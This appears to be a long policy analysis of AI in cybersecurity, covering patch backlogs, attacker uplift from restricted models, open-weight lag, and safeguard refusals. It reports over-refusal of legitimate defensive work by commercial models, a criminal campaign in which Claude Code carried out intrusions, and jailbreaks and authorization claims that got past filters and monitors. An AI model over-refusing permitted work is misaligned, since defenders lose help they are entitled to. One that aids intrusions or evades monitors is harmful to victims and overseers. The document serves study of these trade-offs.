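The number of published flaws an organization has open at any time is roughly the rate at which relevant fixes arrive multiplied by the average time it takes to install one. If 20 fixes arrive each month and each takes 43 days to install, about 29 flaws are open. If the number of fixes arriving doubles, about 57 are open, and the organization would have to cut its average installation time to about 21 days to keep the number at 29. Verizon's figures show that installation times were rising even before the surge.

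Counting every flaw equally overstates the danger, because attackers use only about one in a hundred. An organization that could identify and repair those flaws could safely leave the rest for later. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, the shortest deadline is three days, and agencies judge each flaw by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. But it is hard to identify those flaws in advance. In the Qualys records for 2025, organizations had repaired only 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%.

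Bundling fixes also reduces the work. Microsoft puts a month's Windows fixes into one update, so fixing 300 flaws takes no more restarts than fixing 30. Google released 3,686 security fixes for Chrome on computers between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025, and most users received them automatically. Cloud companies go further and fix flaws on their own servers, often without publishing an entry that attackers could study.

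Faster discovery helps when the maker can install the fix itself or catches the flaw before release. When customers have to install the fix, it helps those who do so before attackers can build an exploit. For everyone else, it replaces some unknown flaws with known ones, which leaves them better off only if attackers would have found many of those flaws anyway. For curl's obscure, low-severity flaws, the main burden is staff time. For serious flaws in equipment that has no fix, owners gain only a warning, which is useful if they can disconnect the device from the internet or replace it.

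The harm from denying defenders a flaw-finding model varies in the same way. A browser maker with automatic updates loses the chance to protect its users within days. A supermarket with an abandoned controller loses very little, and may even be safer if nobody publishes the flaws, as long as attackers don't have a model that finds them.

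## How much do restricted models add to what attackers already have?

Attackers looking for flaws in an abandoned refrigeration controller can use other tools besides a restricted model, so the model's uplift has to be measured against the best of those tools. If a gang can break into 20 clinics a month with free tools and could break into 22 if it also had a restricted model, the restriction prevents two break-ins a month.

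The best alternative to a restricted model differs between attackers. An intelligence service can employ people who find zero-days themselves, while a teenager depends on what he can download. These alternatives also improve over time, so a restriction that made sense when a developer imposed it can become pointless even if the model doesn't change.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers no advantage over scanners, fuzzers, public exploit collections and similar resources is rated 0, regardless of the other three factors.

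Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a real flaw in a widely used Java logging library. It treats the jailbreak as serious in December 2021 because it assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero, even though the model does exactly the same thing.

The example simplifies the baseline, because somebody did find Log4Shell in 2021 without such a model. A well-staffed attacker might have found it too, and the model would then have saved them time without giving them a new ability. The example's figure of zero gain today also covers only finding the flaw. Some machines stay unpatched for years, and a model that could break into thousands of them overnight would help attackers even though the flaw is well known. Anthropic's definition allows for this, since it counts a large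 speed-up for experts as a gain.

### What attackers can get without a restricted model

Anyone can download Kali Linux, a free operating system with a large collection of security tools. Public exploit frameworks bundle working exploits for known flaws, so the user only has to choose a target and a flaw it has. Companies sell more polished products to professional testers, and criminals use pirated copies. Some criminals rent out ransomware to others for a share of the proceeds, and some sell kits for phishing, which means tricking people by email or text message into giving up passwords or installing malware.

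Initial access brokers are criminals who sell access to particular organizations, often through passwords that malware has copied from an employee's computer. Help Net Security reports that Verizon looked at ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked before the attack and found that half of them had the leak within the previous 95 days. Someone who buys these passwords doesn't need an exploit to get in.

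Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, 31% began with an exploited flaw and 35% with a password or a deceived person. The 35% consists of 13% that began with stolen or guessed credentials, 16% with phishing, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker talks somebody into helping, often by phone. Credentials played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches.

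Exploiting a flaw doesn't require a new exploit either. Verizon examined 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had tried to use in the previous year. Attackers tried to use nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80% of those had been in the CVE catalog since before 2024. Many of these attempts presumably fail, so successful break-ins may involve newer flaws more often.

A model that writes new exploits would therefore have made little difference to much of the crime in Verizon's data. But attackers favor passwords and old flaws partly because new exploits are expensive. If a model made exploits cheap, attackers would use more of them, so the 2025 figures can't show what would happen after an unrestricted release. The share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw had already risen from 20% the year before, though some of the increase may be because Verizon collected more data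 on mass extortion campaigns this time.

### What criminals have used AI for

The most detailed records of criminal use come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Users sought Claude's help with building tools, mostly malware, in 69% of the accounts, and with disguising files or code in 65%. They used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine inside a network to others, in only 54 accounts (6.5%).

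Most of what these users wanted already existed. Verizon, which worked with Anthropic on similar data, found that the typical technique in AI-assisted malware already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in one known program or none. Still, a criminal who couldn't have adapted any of those programs may get a working version from a model, so a model can make an attacker more capable even when the technique is familiar.

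Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which they take as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things. The score is weak evidence for this because it combines the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it can rise without any increase in uplift. The researchers say better detection may explain part of the change. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they couldn't see criminals who used another company's model or ran their own.

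The strongest recorded case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributes to a group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a Kali Linux machine and connected it to open-source testing tools. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude itself carried out reconnaissance, broke into systems, moved through networks and took data, deciding what to do next. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group received a risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

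GTG-1002 used free tools and common techniques, so Claude mainly added labor. That is still a large gain, because an intruder's working hours limit how many networks he can handle at once. The case is weaker evidence about restricted models, however, because Claude Code was a public product. It shows that a publicly available model can help attackers substantially without finding any new kind of flaw.

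More recent reports of AI-assisted attacks are less detailed. The Jakarta Post mentions separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a translated phishing email to an agent that runs the whole operation.

### What the simulated networks add

Tests on simulated networks can compare models directly because every model faces the same target. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the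 range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction still had an effect, because an attacker would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use GPT-5.5. But from then on, keeping that level of ability from attackers depended on both companies' safeguards instead of Anthropic's alone.

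"The Last Ones" has no defenders and contains a planted route to its goal, unlike Zero Energy, the harder range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved later in the year. On Zero Energy, the models began on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no password. Their only instruction was to obtain the hash, an encoded form, of the administrator's password for the part of the network that held research. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, well over twice the time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

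The newer models' predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same network, so their gain over it was the largest this test could measure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In other respects it was easier to attack than a real target. AISI left out human defenders, misconfigured a router, and switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials but didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

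These tests compare models with one another. Measuring uplift for a human attacker would take a controlled trial. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of hackers to use the restricted model and the other half to use ordinary tools plus the best open-weight model, with the same targets for both. The difference in results would be the uplift, and running the trial separately with novices and experts would show who gains more. Anthropic's account records and the simulated networks can't replace such a trial because they don't show what the attackers would have achieved without the model.

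### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models are a particularly important alternative because their developers can't take them back. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The comparison used 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website, and AISI's simulated networks.

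| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex: similar | 4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5: similar | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5: similar | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5: worse | More than 7 months |

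AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's weak result on the networks, which AISI considers less reliable because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

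A later estimate is similar. On an index of cyber ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

A restriction can keep an ability from attackers only until open-weight models catch up. Suppose a developer restricts a model in January because it is unusually good at writing exploits, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in June. After June the restriction stops few attackers, but it still blocks defenders who use the January model. By then the developer probably has a stronger model, and the same reasoning applies to it. So a lag of about half a year supports restricting the newest models and regularly reviewing restrictions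 on older ones. Indefinite restrictions are much harder to justify.

AISI describes the half-year lag as a window in which defenders can prepare. Whether that is long enough depends on the defender. The median time to fix a known exploited flaw is 43 days, well under half a year, but many of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known fix after five months.

An average lag can also hide a sudden jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An early sign came from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested jointly in July. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished 1 attempt in 10. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, completed 16 steps, so the lag on this test was about as long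 as AISI had estimated.

The gap was much wider on exploits. The two institutes gave the models 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and measured how far each could get toward a working exploit. The best American models managed to run code of their choosing for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. With 41 failures, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as 7%, but an attacker who wanted a browser exploit in July would have gained a great deal from the restricted models. The institutes had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the capability that restriction was withholding.

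Moonshot AI has since released the weights of its model Kimi K3, TechInformed reports. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which is far too much for a home computer, though attackers can rent machines that are large enough. Price is less of an obstacle than hardware. AISI estimates that a long attack run on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

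### Skill and scale

A model can help attackers do things they couldn't do before, or do more of what they already can. Novices seem likely to gain more from the first kind of help and experts from the second. Anthropic's records partly support this. Anthropic says AI can now carry out steps inside a compromised network that used to require technical knowledge. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in it. But the records are better evidence of what users asked for than of what they achieved, and a novice who asks for a sophisticated attack may fail to carry it out.

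A user's skill matters less when the model can do more alone. The models needed only a goal and a starting point on Zero Energy, so a novice with an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra might have got as far as an expert. But a novice may not need Astra to attack weak targets, since CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has network access. Restricting the strongest models therefore protects well-defended targets most, at least until open-weight models catch up, and does much less to protect a small business with an unpatched server.

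*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* focuses mainly on scale. Like Murphy and Stone, the paper predicts that AI will expose organizations that the shortage of skilled attackers has protected. It argues that even mediocre AI hackers would be enough, because an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets needs only a few successes.

By a rough estimate, an attacker needs few successful runs to cover the cost of the AI. According to Verizon, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If those figures were typical, a successful attack would bring in about $43,000 on average. At $85 per run, the attacker would break even if one run in 500 succeeded. If he targeted small businesses and 31% still paid, but only $5,000 each, he would need about one success in 18. These estimates leave out his other costs, and real networks are often harder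 to attack than simulated ones because somebody may notice the failed attempts.

Restrictions also matter less on easy targets when attackers can make many attempts. If a run costs $85, a model that succeeds in seven attempts out of ten costs about $121 per success, and one that succeeds in one out of ten costs $850. Both are small compared with $43,000, so an attacker with the weaker model can compensate by trying more often. This doesn't work if the weaker model has no realistic chance of success, as may have been the case for Kimi K3 and the V8 exploits.

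*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes that developers train agents to attack, because attackers can escape safeguards by running their own models. Developers would keep these agents inside closely audited simulated networks and use what they learn to train separate agents that can only defend. The paper answers several objections. One is that criminals may be slow to adopt AI agents, because break-ins require stealth and reliability. The paper argues that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first but still worth using, and that automating only part of an attack would already change its economics. Another objection is that AI progress could stall. The paper argues that planning on a stall is too risky, and progress on AISI's ranges since February has made one look less likely.

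By then, GTG-1002 had shown that at least one capable group was willing to rely on an agent. It is less clear how far others have followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October" and saw as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He takes reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working. Disclosures are also a poor measure of attacks, since most published flaws are never exploited.

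A more serious objection is that the paper's remedy depends on the kind of control it distrusts. It argues that access restrictions fail because gated models can leak or be copied, yet it would keep its own attack-trained agents behind staged releases and isolated networks. If those barriers can hold, similar ones might keep strong general models from criminals for a useful period. If they can't, training agents to attack would add to the supply of dangerous models. The paper acknowledges that keeping such abilities in the hands of responsible researchers is a significant challenge. It suggests strict access control but doesn't show that this would work better for its agents than for anyone else's.

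Part of the proposal is also out of date. In February 2026 the paper described agents trained to discover zero-days as underexplored. By December two general-purpose models had broken into Zero Energy using techniques they devised themselves, so defenders no longer have to wait for a specially trained attacker. They also don't need one to learn about the old flaws that attackers try to exploit almost every day, because CISA already lists them.

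## How often do safeguards block defenders?

In published tests, AI models refuse or block between zero and 70% of legitimate security requests, depending on the model and the task. The open-weight models that attackers can run today refuse almost none. The strongest commercial models refuse or block many more, mostly because of the filters their developers put around them.

### A student competition

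In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep a live network running while professional testers attack it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the competition and the answers three models from 2024 gave. It counted every refusal as a mistake because every request came from someone authorized to defend the network.

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (configuring machines to be harder to attack), at 43.8%. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

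Requests containing any of eleven attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Part of this gap may come from what the students were asking for, because the two groups contained different requests, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. The percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained an attack word, so about seven-eighths of the refusals came from requests without one.

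Campbell and colleagues' analysis suggests that the models' refusals depend on the overall meaning of a request. They trained one program to predict refusals from attack words and claims of authorization, and another to predict them from a numerical summary of the whole request. Given one refused and one answered request, the first program would identify the refused one 57% of the time, little better than guessing, and the second would do so 83% of the time.

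Students who mentioned that they were authorized, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than students who didn't (11.6%). When a request contained both an attack word and a sign of authorization, the refusal rate was 50%, the highest in the study, though that figure appears to be based on only about ten requests.

To test whether claiming authorization itself caused refusals, the researchers had a model rewrite requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a student had asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on the network, to train people for a competition tryout. Llama refused, then helped when the rewritten request called it a "cybersecurity challenge". The drop amounts to about ten fewer refusals. Some refused requests might have succeeded on a second try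 without rewriting, so a better test would also have resubmitted the original wording.

An attacker can type "I'm authorized" as easily as a student can, so a model is justified in ignoring the claim. That is no reason to treat someone who makes it as more suspicious than someone who says nothing.

The way the researchers detected refusals also limits the results. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't help", but also for "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A useful answer on how to block potentially malicious traffic would therefore count as a refusal, which might help explain why system hardening had the highest refusal rate. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%.

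They conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate may be about right. The reported 80% agreement between the search and the readers implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers weren't refusals, and that the search missed about five refusals among the 100 unflagged answers. Only about 12% of a random sample would have been flagged, so this sample must have been chosen some other way. If it was half flagged and half unflagged by design, the two kinds of error nearly cancel across the full set, leaving a rate of about 12%. The rates for particular tasks could still be quite inaccurate.

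The study also had no malicious requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the models refused attackers more often than students. It doesn't report whether teams that were refused more often did worse in the competition.

### Tests that include harmful requests

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test by Meta, asked the same models for help with real attacks and with harmless tasks that looked malicious. It defined the false refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. Several models had rates below 15%. CodeLlama-70B, a programming model from Meta, refused 70% of the harmless prompts, although it refused the harmful ones about as often as other leading models did. Its extra refusals therefore added little or no protection.

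The best evidence on current models is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), which covered 430 known vulnerabilities. For each one, the researchers asked the model in separate sessions to find and explain the flaw, to build a demonstration that triggers it, and to write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each demonstration on a four-point scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do to use it. The researchers counted the explanations and the demonstrations at the two lower levels as safe (587 requests), and the demonstrations at the two higher levels and all exploits as risky (703 requests).

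Five of the seven commercial models blocked every risky request, but they also blocked between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The table gives the shares, calculated from the paper's totals, for three of those five models and for one open-weight model.

| Share of requests blocked | Explaining a flaw | Low-risk demonstrations | All safe requests | All risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
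| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's 28% comes almost entirely from low-risk demonstrations. Those blocks were mostly a matter of policy, since OpenAI had announced before the launch that only a group of testers would get help with advanced cybersecurity work at first. Whether the blocks are mistakes depends on where one draws the line between safe and risky, and experts disagree about that too. Two experts rating the same demonstration put it on opposite sides of the line about 18% of the time.

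Claude Opus 5.5's blocks are harder to justify, because it refused about half of the requests that asked it only to find and explain a flaw. Anthropic's four categories do restrict some of this work, but the flaws in the test were all already known, and the open-weight models hardly ever refused to look for them.

Two commercial models were not good at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones, and both let some high-risk ones through. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 93% of the low-risk demonstrations but only 75.8% of the high-risk ones, when a safeguard should block more of the high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 3.8% and 12.8%, respectively.

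Of 5,614 refusals by commercial models, 99.5% came from the developer's filters rather than the models themselves. The filters either stopped the answer or switched to a weaker model. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals were switches to Claude Opus 5. The test counted each switch as a refusal and stopped there, but in ordinary use Opus 5 would have taken over. So the 62% is the share of safe requests on which users would have lost the stronger model, and some of them would still have got a useful answer.

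The filters also differed in how early they blocked sessions. Astra's blocks were almost all immediate, while Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on average before a filter stopped it. In 12 blocked sessions with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra, the model's workspace already contained a working demonstration or exploit. A block that late wastes an honest user's time and doesn't keep the result from an attacker.

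Newer filters can be better at both allowing safe requests and blocking risky ones. Astra blocked 28% of safe requests and GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 44%, while both blocked every risky request. OpenAI claims a similar improvement for Astra across all topics.

Saebo and colleagues also tested 50 of the tasks with an added line in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a hired penetration tester or someone evaluating models. Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of safe requests without the line and 37.0% to 50.7% with it. GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 54.5% of risky requests without the line and as few as 20.8% with it. The other three models barely changed. Stating a purpose didn't help honest users in this test, and it got more risky requests past one model, which supports part of what Campbell and colleagues found with much older models.

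Developers could instead judge requests by their content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing an answer's contribution to an attack and its potential harm against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. It also considers technical complexity, which affects both sides. This approach doesn't rely on claims that nobody can check, but an attacker and a defender who ask for the same thing get the same answer.

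CyberDualEval doesn't measure how often safeguards block a security team in a normal week. The researchers ran each request once, and every request was about a software vulnerability. The test left out log analysis and patching, which Anthropic's filters are meant to allow.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Classifiers refuse some harmless requests by design, because those requests fall within a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the margin. If the classifier slightly underestimates how dangerous a request is, it will probably still block the request. And if a jailbreak gets a user only slightly past the filter, the user will probably reach only harmless material.

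A volunteer who asks why a test file crashes the invented image library would get an answer if the safeguard's margin is narrow, but might not if it is wide.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small group of trusted partners. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that without its filters, Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted more blocked requests so that it could offer everyone the model's other abilities. If the alternative was keeping Fable 5 from the public, a wide margin was better even for defenders.

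Anthropic widened the range of requests it blocks again in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The new classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

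By Anthropic's account, the extra blocking added little protection. Several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work within the margin. Its strongest argument for blocking the technique is that a known hole in a filter encourages people to look for larger ones, but Anthropic doesn't show that this was likely here.

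Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before this change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The day after launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model, presumably because of its biology filter. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

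Anthropic's early data showed that the filters switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That average covers all filters and all users, so it is weak evidence of how often the filters interrupt security work. For example, if 40 of every 1,000 sessions were security work, the filters could interrupt all 40 and no others, and the average would still be only 4%.

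A developer can also narrow a margin later. Anthropic has since changed its biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests, though its help page still describes the blocking safeguards for Fable 5 and its successor as "intentionally broad".

### Rerouting at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting suspicious coding requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors flagged requests that showed signs of risky cyber activity. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", accepted that legitimate work or even work unrelated to security might be flagged, and asked users to report errors. At first, only a test version of its command-line program notified users on screen when a request was rerouted, so some users could get a worse answer without an obvious sign of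 why. Other products were due to add notifications within days.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is unusual in publishing error rates. One classifier detects whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and a second model then classifies whether the content of those conversations is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI tested the second model on examples that its own cybersecurity experts had labeled.

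| OpenAI's monitor on deliberately hard examples | User prompts | Model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous content that it caught | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Share of flagged content that was really dangerous | 37.1% | 24.1% |

About three-quarters of the responses that the monitor flagged in this test were low-risk. OpenAI says it prioritizes catching dangerous content and that its safeguards will sometimes block low-risk use as a result. The test doesn't show how often this happens in practice. OpenAI picked examples that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor or were on the border between high and low risk, so errors were more likely than in ordinary traffic. But dangerous content was probably also far more common in the test than among real users, which would make the monitor's flags look more accurate than they are in ordinary use.

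By late 2026, even customers with OpenAI's specialized security models could trigger its automated checks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that these may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and that the company may then suspend access while it reviews the activity. If a customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization. The restriction lasts up to seven days unless the customer appeals successfully. A hospital responding to a break-in can't wait a week, though the delay would only be a nuisance for a researcher with a long project.

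### The price of a wider margin

In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million cyber requests came from attackers, and the classifier stopped 950 of those and blocked 19,980 legitimate requests. Suppose that with a wider margin it catches 99% of malicious requests instead of 95%, but wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones instead of 2%. It then stops 990 malicious requests and blocks 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

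The wider margin therefore stops 40 more malicious requests but blocks 29,970 more legitimate ones, or about 750 for each malicious request stopped. If every block takes ten minutes of an honest user's time, stopping one more malicious request takes about 125 hours. That is easy to justify if the request would have got a criminal into a hospital's network, but hard to justify if he can get the same answer from an open-weight model.

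These results depend on how rare attackers are. If 50,000 of the million requests were malicious instead of 1,000, the wide margin would stop 49,500 of them and block 47,500 legitimate ones. Outsiders don't know the real proportion, but it is probably much higher for some requests, such as getting past antivirus software, than for others, such as debugging. Developers could therefore use a wide margin for the first kind and a narrow one for the second.

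If only one response in 1,000 were dangerous, OpenAI's monitor could wrongly flag at most about 0.3% of harmless responses and still match its published accuracy, with 24.1% of its flags correct. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

The average also doesn't show how blocks add up over a long task. If an AI agent investigating an intrusion sent 20 requests, each with an independent 5% chance of being blocked, it would get through all of them only 36% of the time. In practice, blocks would be concentrated in the investigations with the most suspicious material. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent, unlike a person, can't rephrase a blocked request and may report a job as finished when a refusal stopped it halfway. They didn't test any agents, but a well-designed one could at least report the block or try another model.

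### Do defenders bear most of the burden?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals mostly hurt defenders, because attackers can choose models without safeguards. Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls the harm to defenders a "safety penalty" and claims that it doesn't affect attackers.

CyberDualEval supports the argument that attackers have other options when a model refuses them. The three open-weight models it tested each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and completed between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Skilled attackers can also try to get past a commercial model's safeguards. Testers hired to attack OpenAI's monitor spent 1,375 hours and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they were given. Britain's AISI took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on most of OpenAI's test prompts when it could retry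 many times. An honest user who is blocked by mistake is much less likely to try either option.

But defenders can download the same open-weight models. In CyberDualEval, these models completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests that the researchers could check. That was more than any commercial model, because the benchmark counted a blocked request as a failure. When its filters let it answer, Opus 5.5 succeeded 78.1% of the time, so a defender who switches to an open-weight model gives up some quality but is blocked less often. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made this switch in July 2026 after a commercial model refused to help analyze a break-in.

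Hugging Face had the expertise to do that quickly, but Cisco Talos doubts that most security teams have it. Running a model in-house takes specialized staff and expensive hardware that can take months to arrive. A company can instead rent machines from a provider that adds no filters, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared machines may come with filters. It can also keep using a commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model of its own, but it must then maintain two systems. Cisco Talos also suggests that whole industries could share an unrestricted model, though members would have to agree on rules and might all need it at once in a crisis. The post is an opinion piece and gives no figures for how many teams lack a fallback.

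Timing also favors attackers, who can pick a model weeks before they need it, while a defender may first discover a refusal during an attack. A team can avoid most of this problem by testing its tools on old malware samples and setting up a second model beforehand. Small organizations without security staff are the least likely to have done this. They also depend most on products that other companies build on commercial models, where they can't choose the model.

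Safeguards burden attackers to some extent too. In July 2026, the best American models could exploit recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and the open-weight Kimi K3 could not, so a criminal who wanted that ability had no easy substitute. A defender who only wanted to find and fix flaws in the same code could get much of the benefit from weaker models. The claim that defenders bear most of the burden is therefore strongest for routine work, such as explaining a known flaw or debugging a crash, where a free model is good enough for attackers, and weakest for writing new exploits against well-protected software.

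Better measurements would help show how large the burden is. Cisco Talos advises security teams to record how often their models refuse them. Developers could also publish the share of blocked requests that were legitimate, based on expert review of a random sample from customers whose identity and work they have already checked. Figures for all traffic don't measure the burden on defenders, because most users never ask about security.

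## What happened when defenders lost access in mid-2026?

In the summer of 2026, defenders twice lost access to leading American models at short notice. In June, US export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for everyone. In July, the safeguards on commercial models stopped the AI company Hugging Face from using them to investigate a break-in. Many people said at the time that defense had suffered, but hardly anyone measured the effect.

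### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to some Project Glasswing partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass cybersecurity questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

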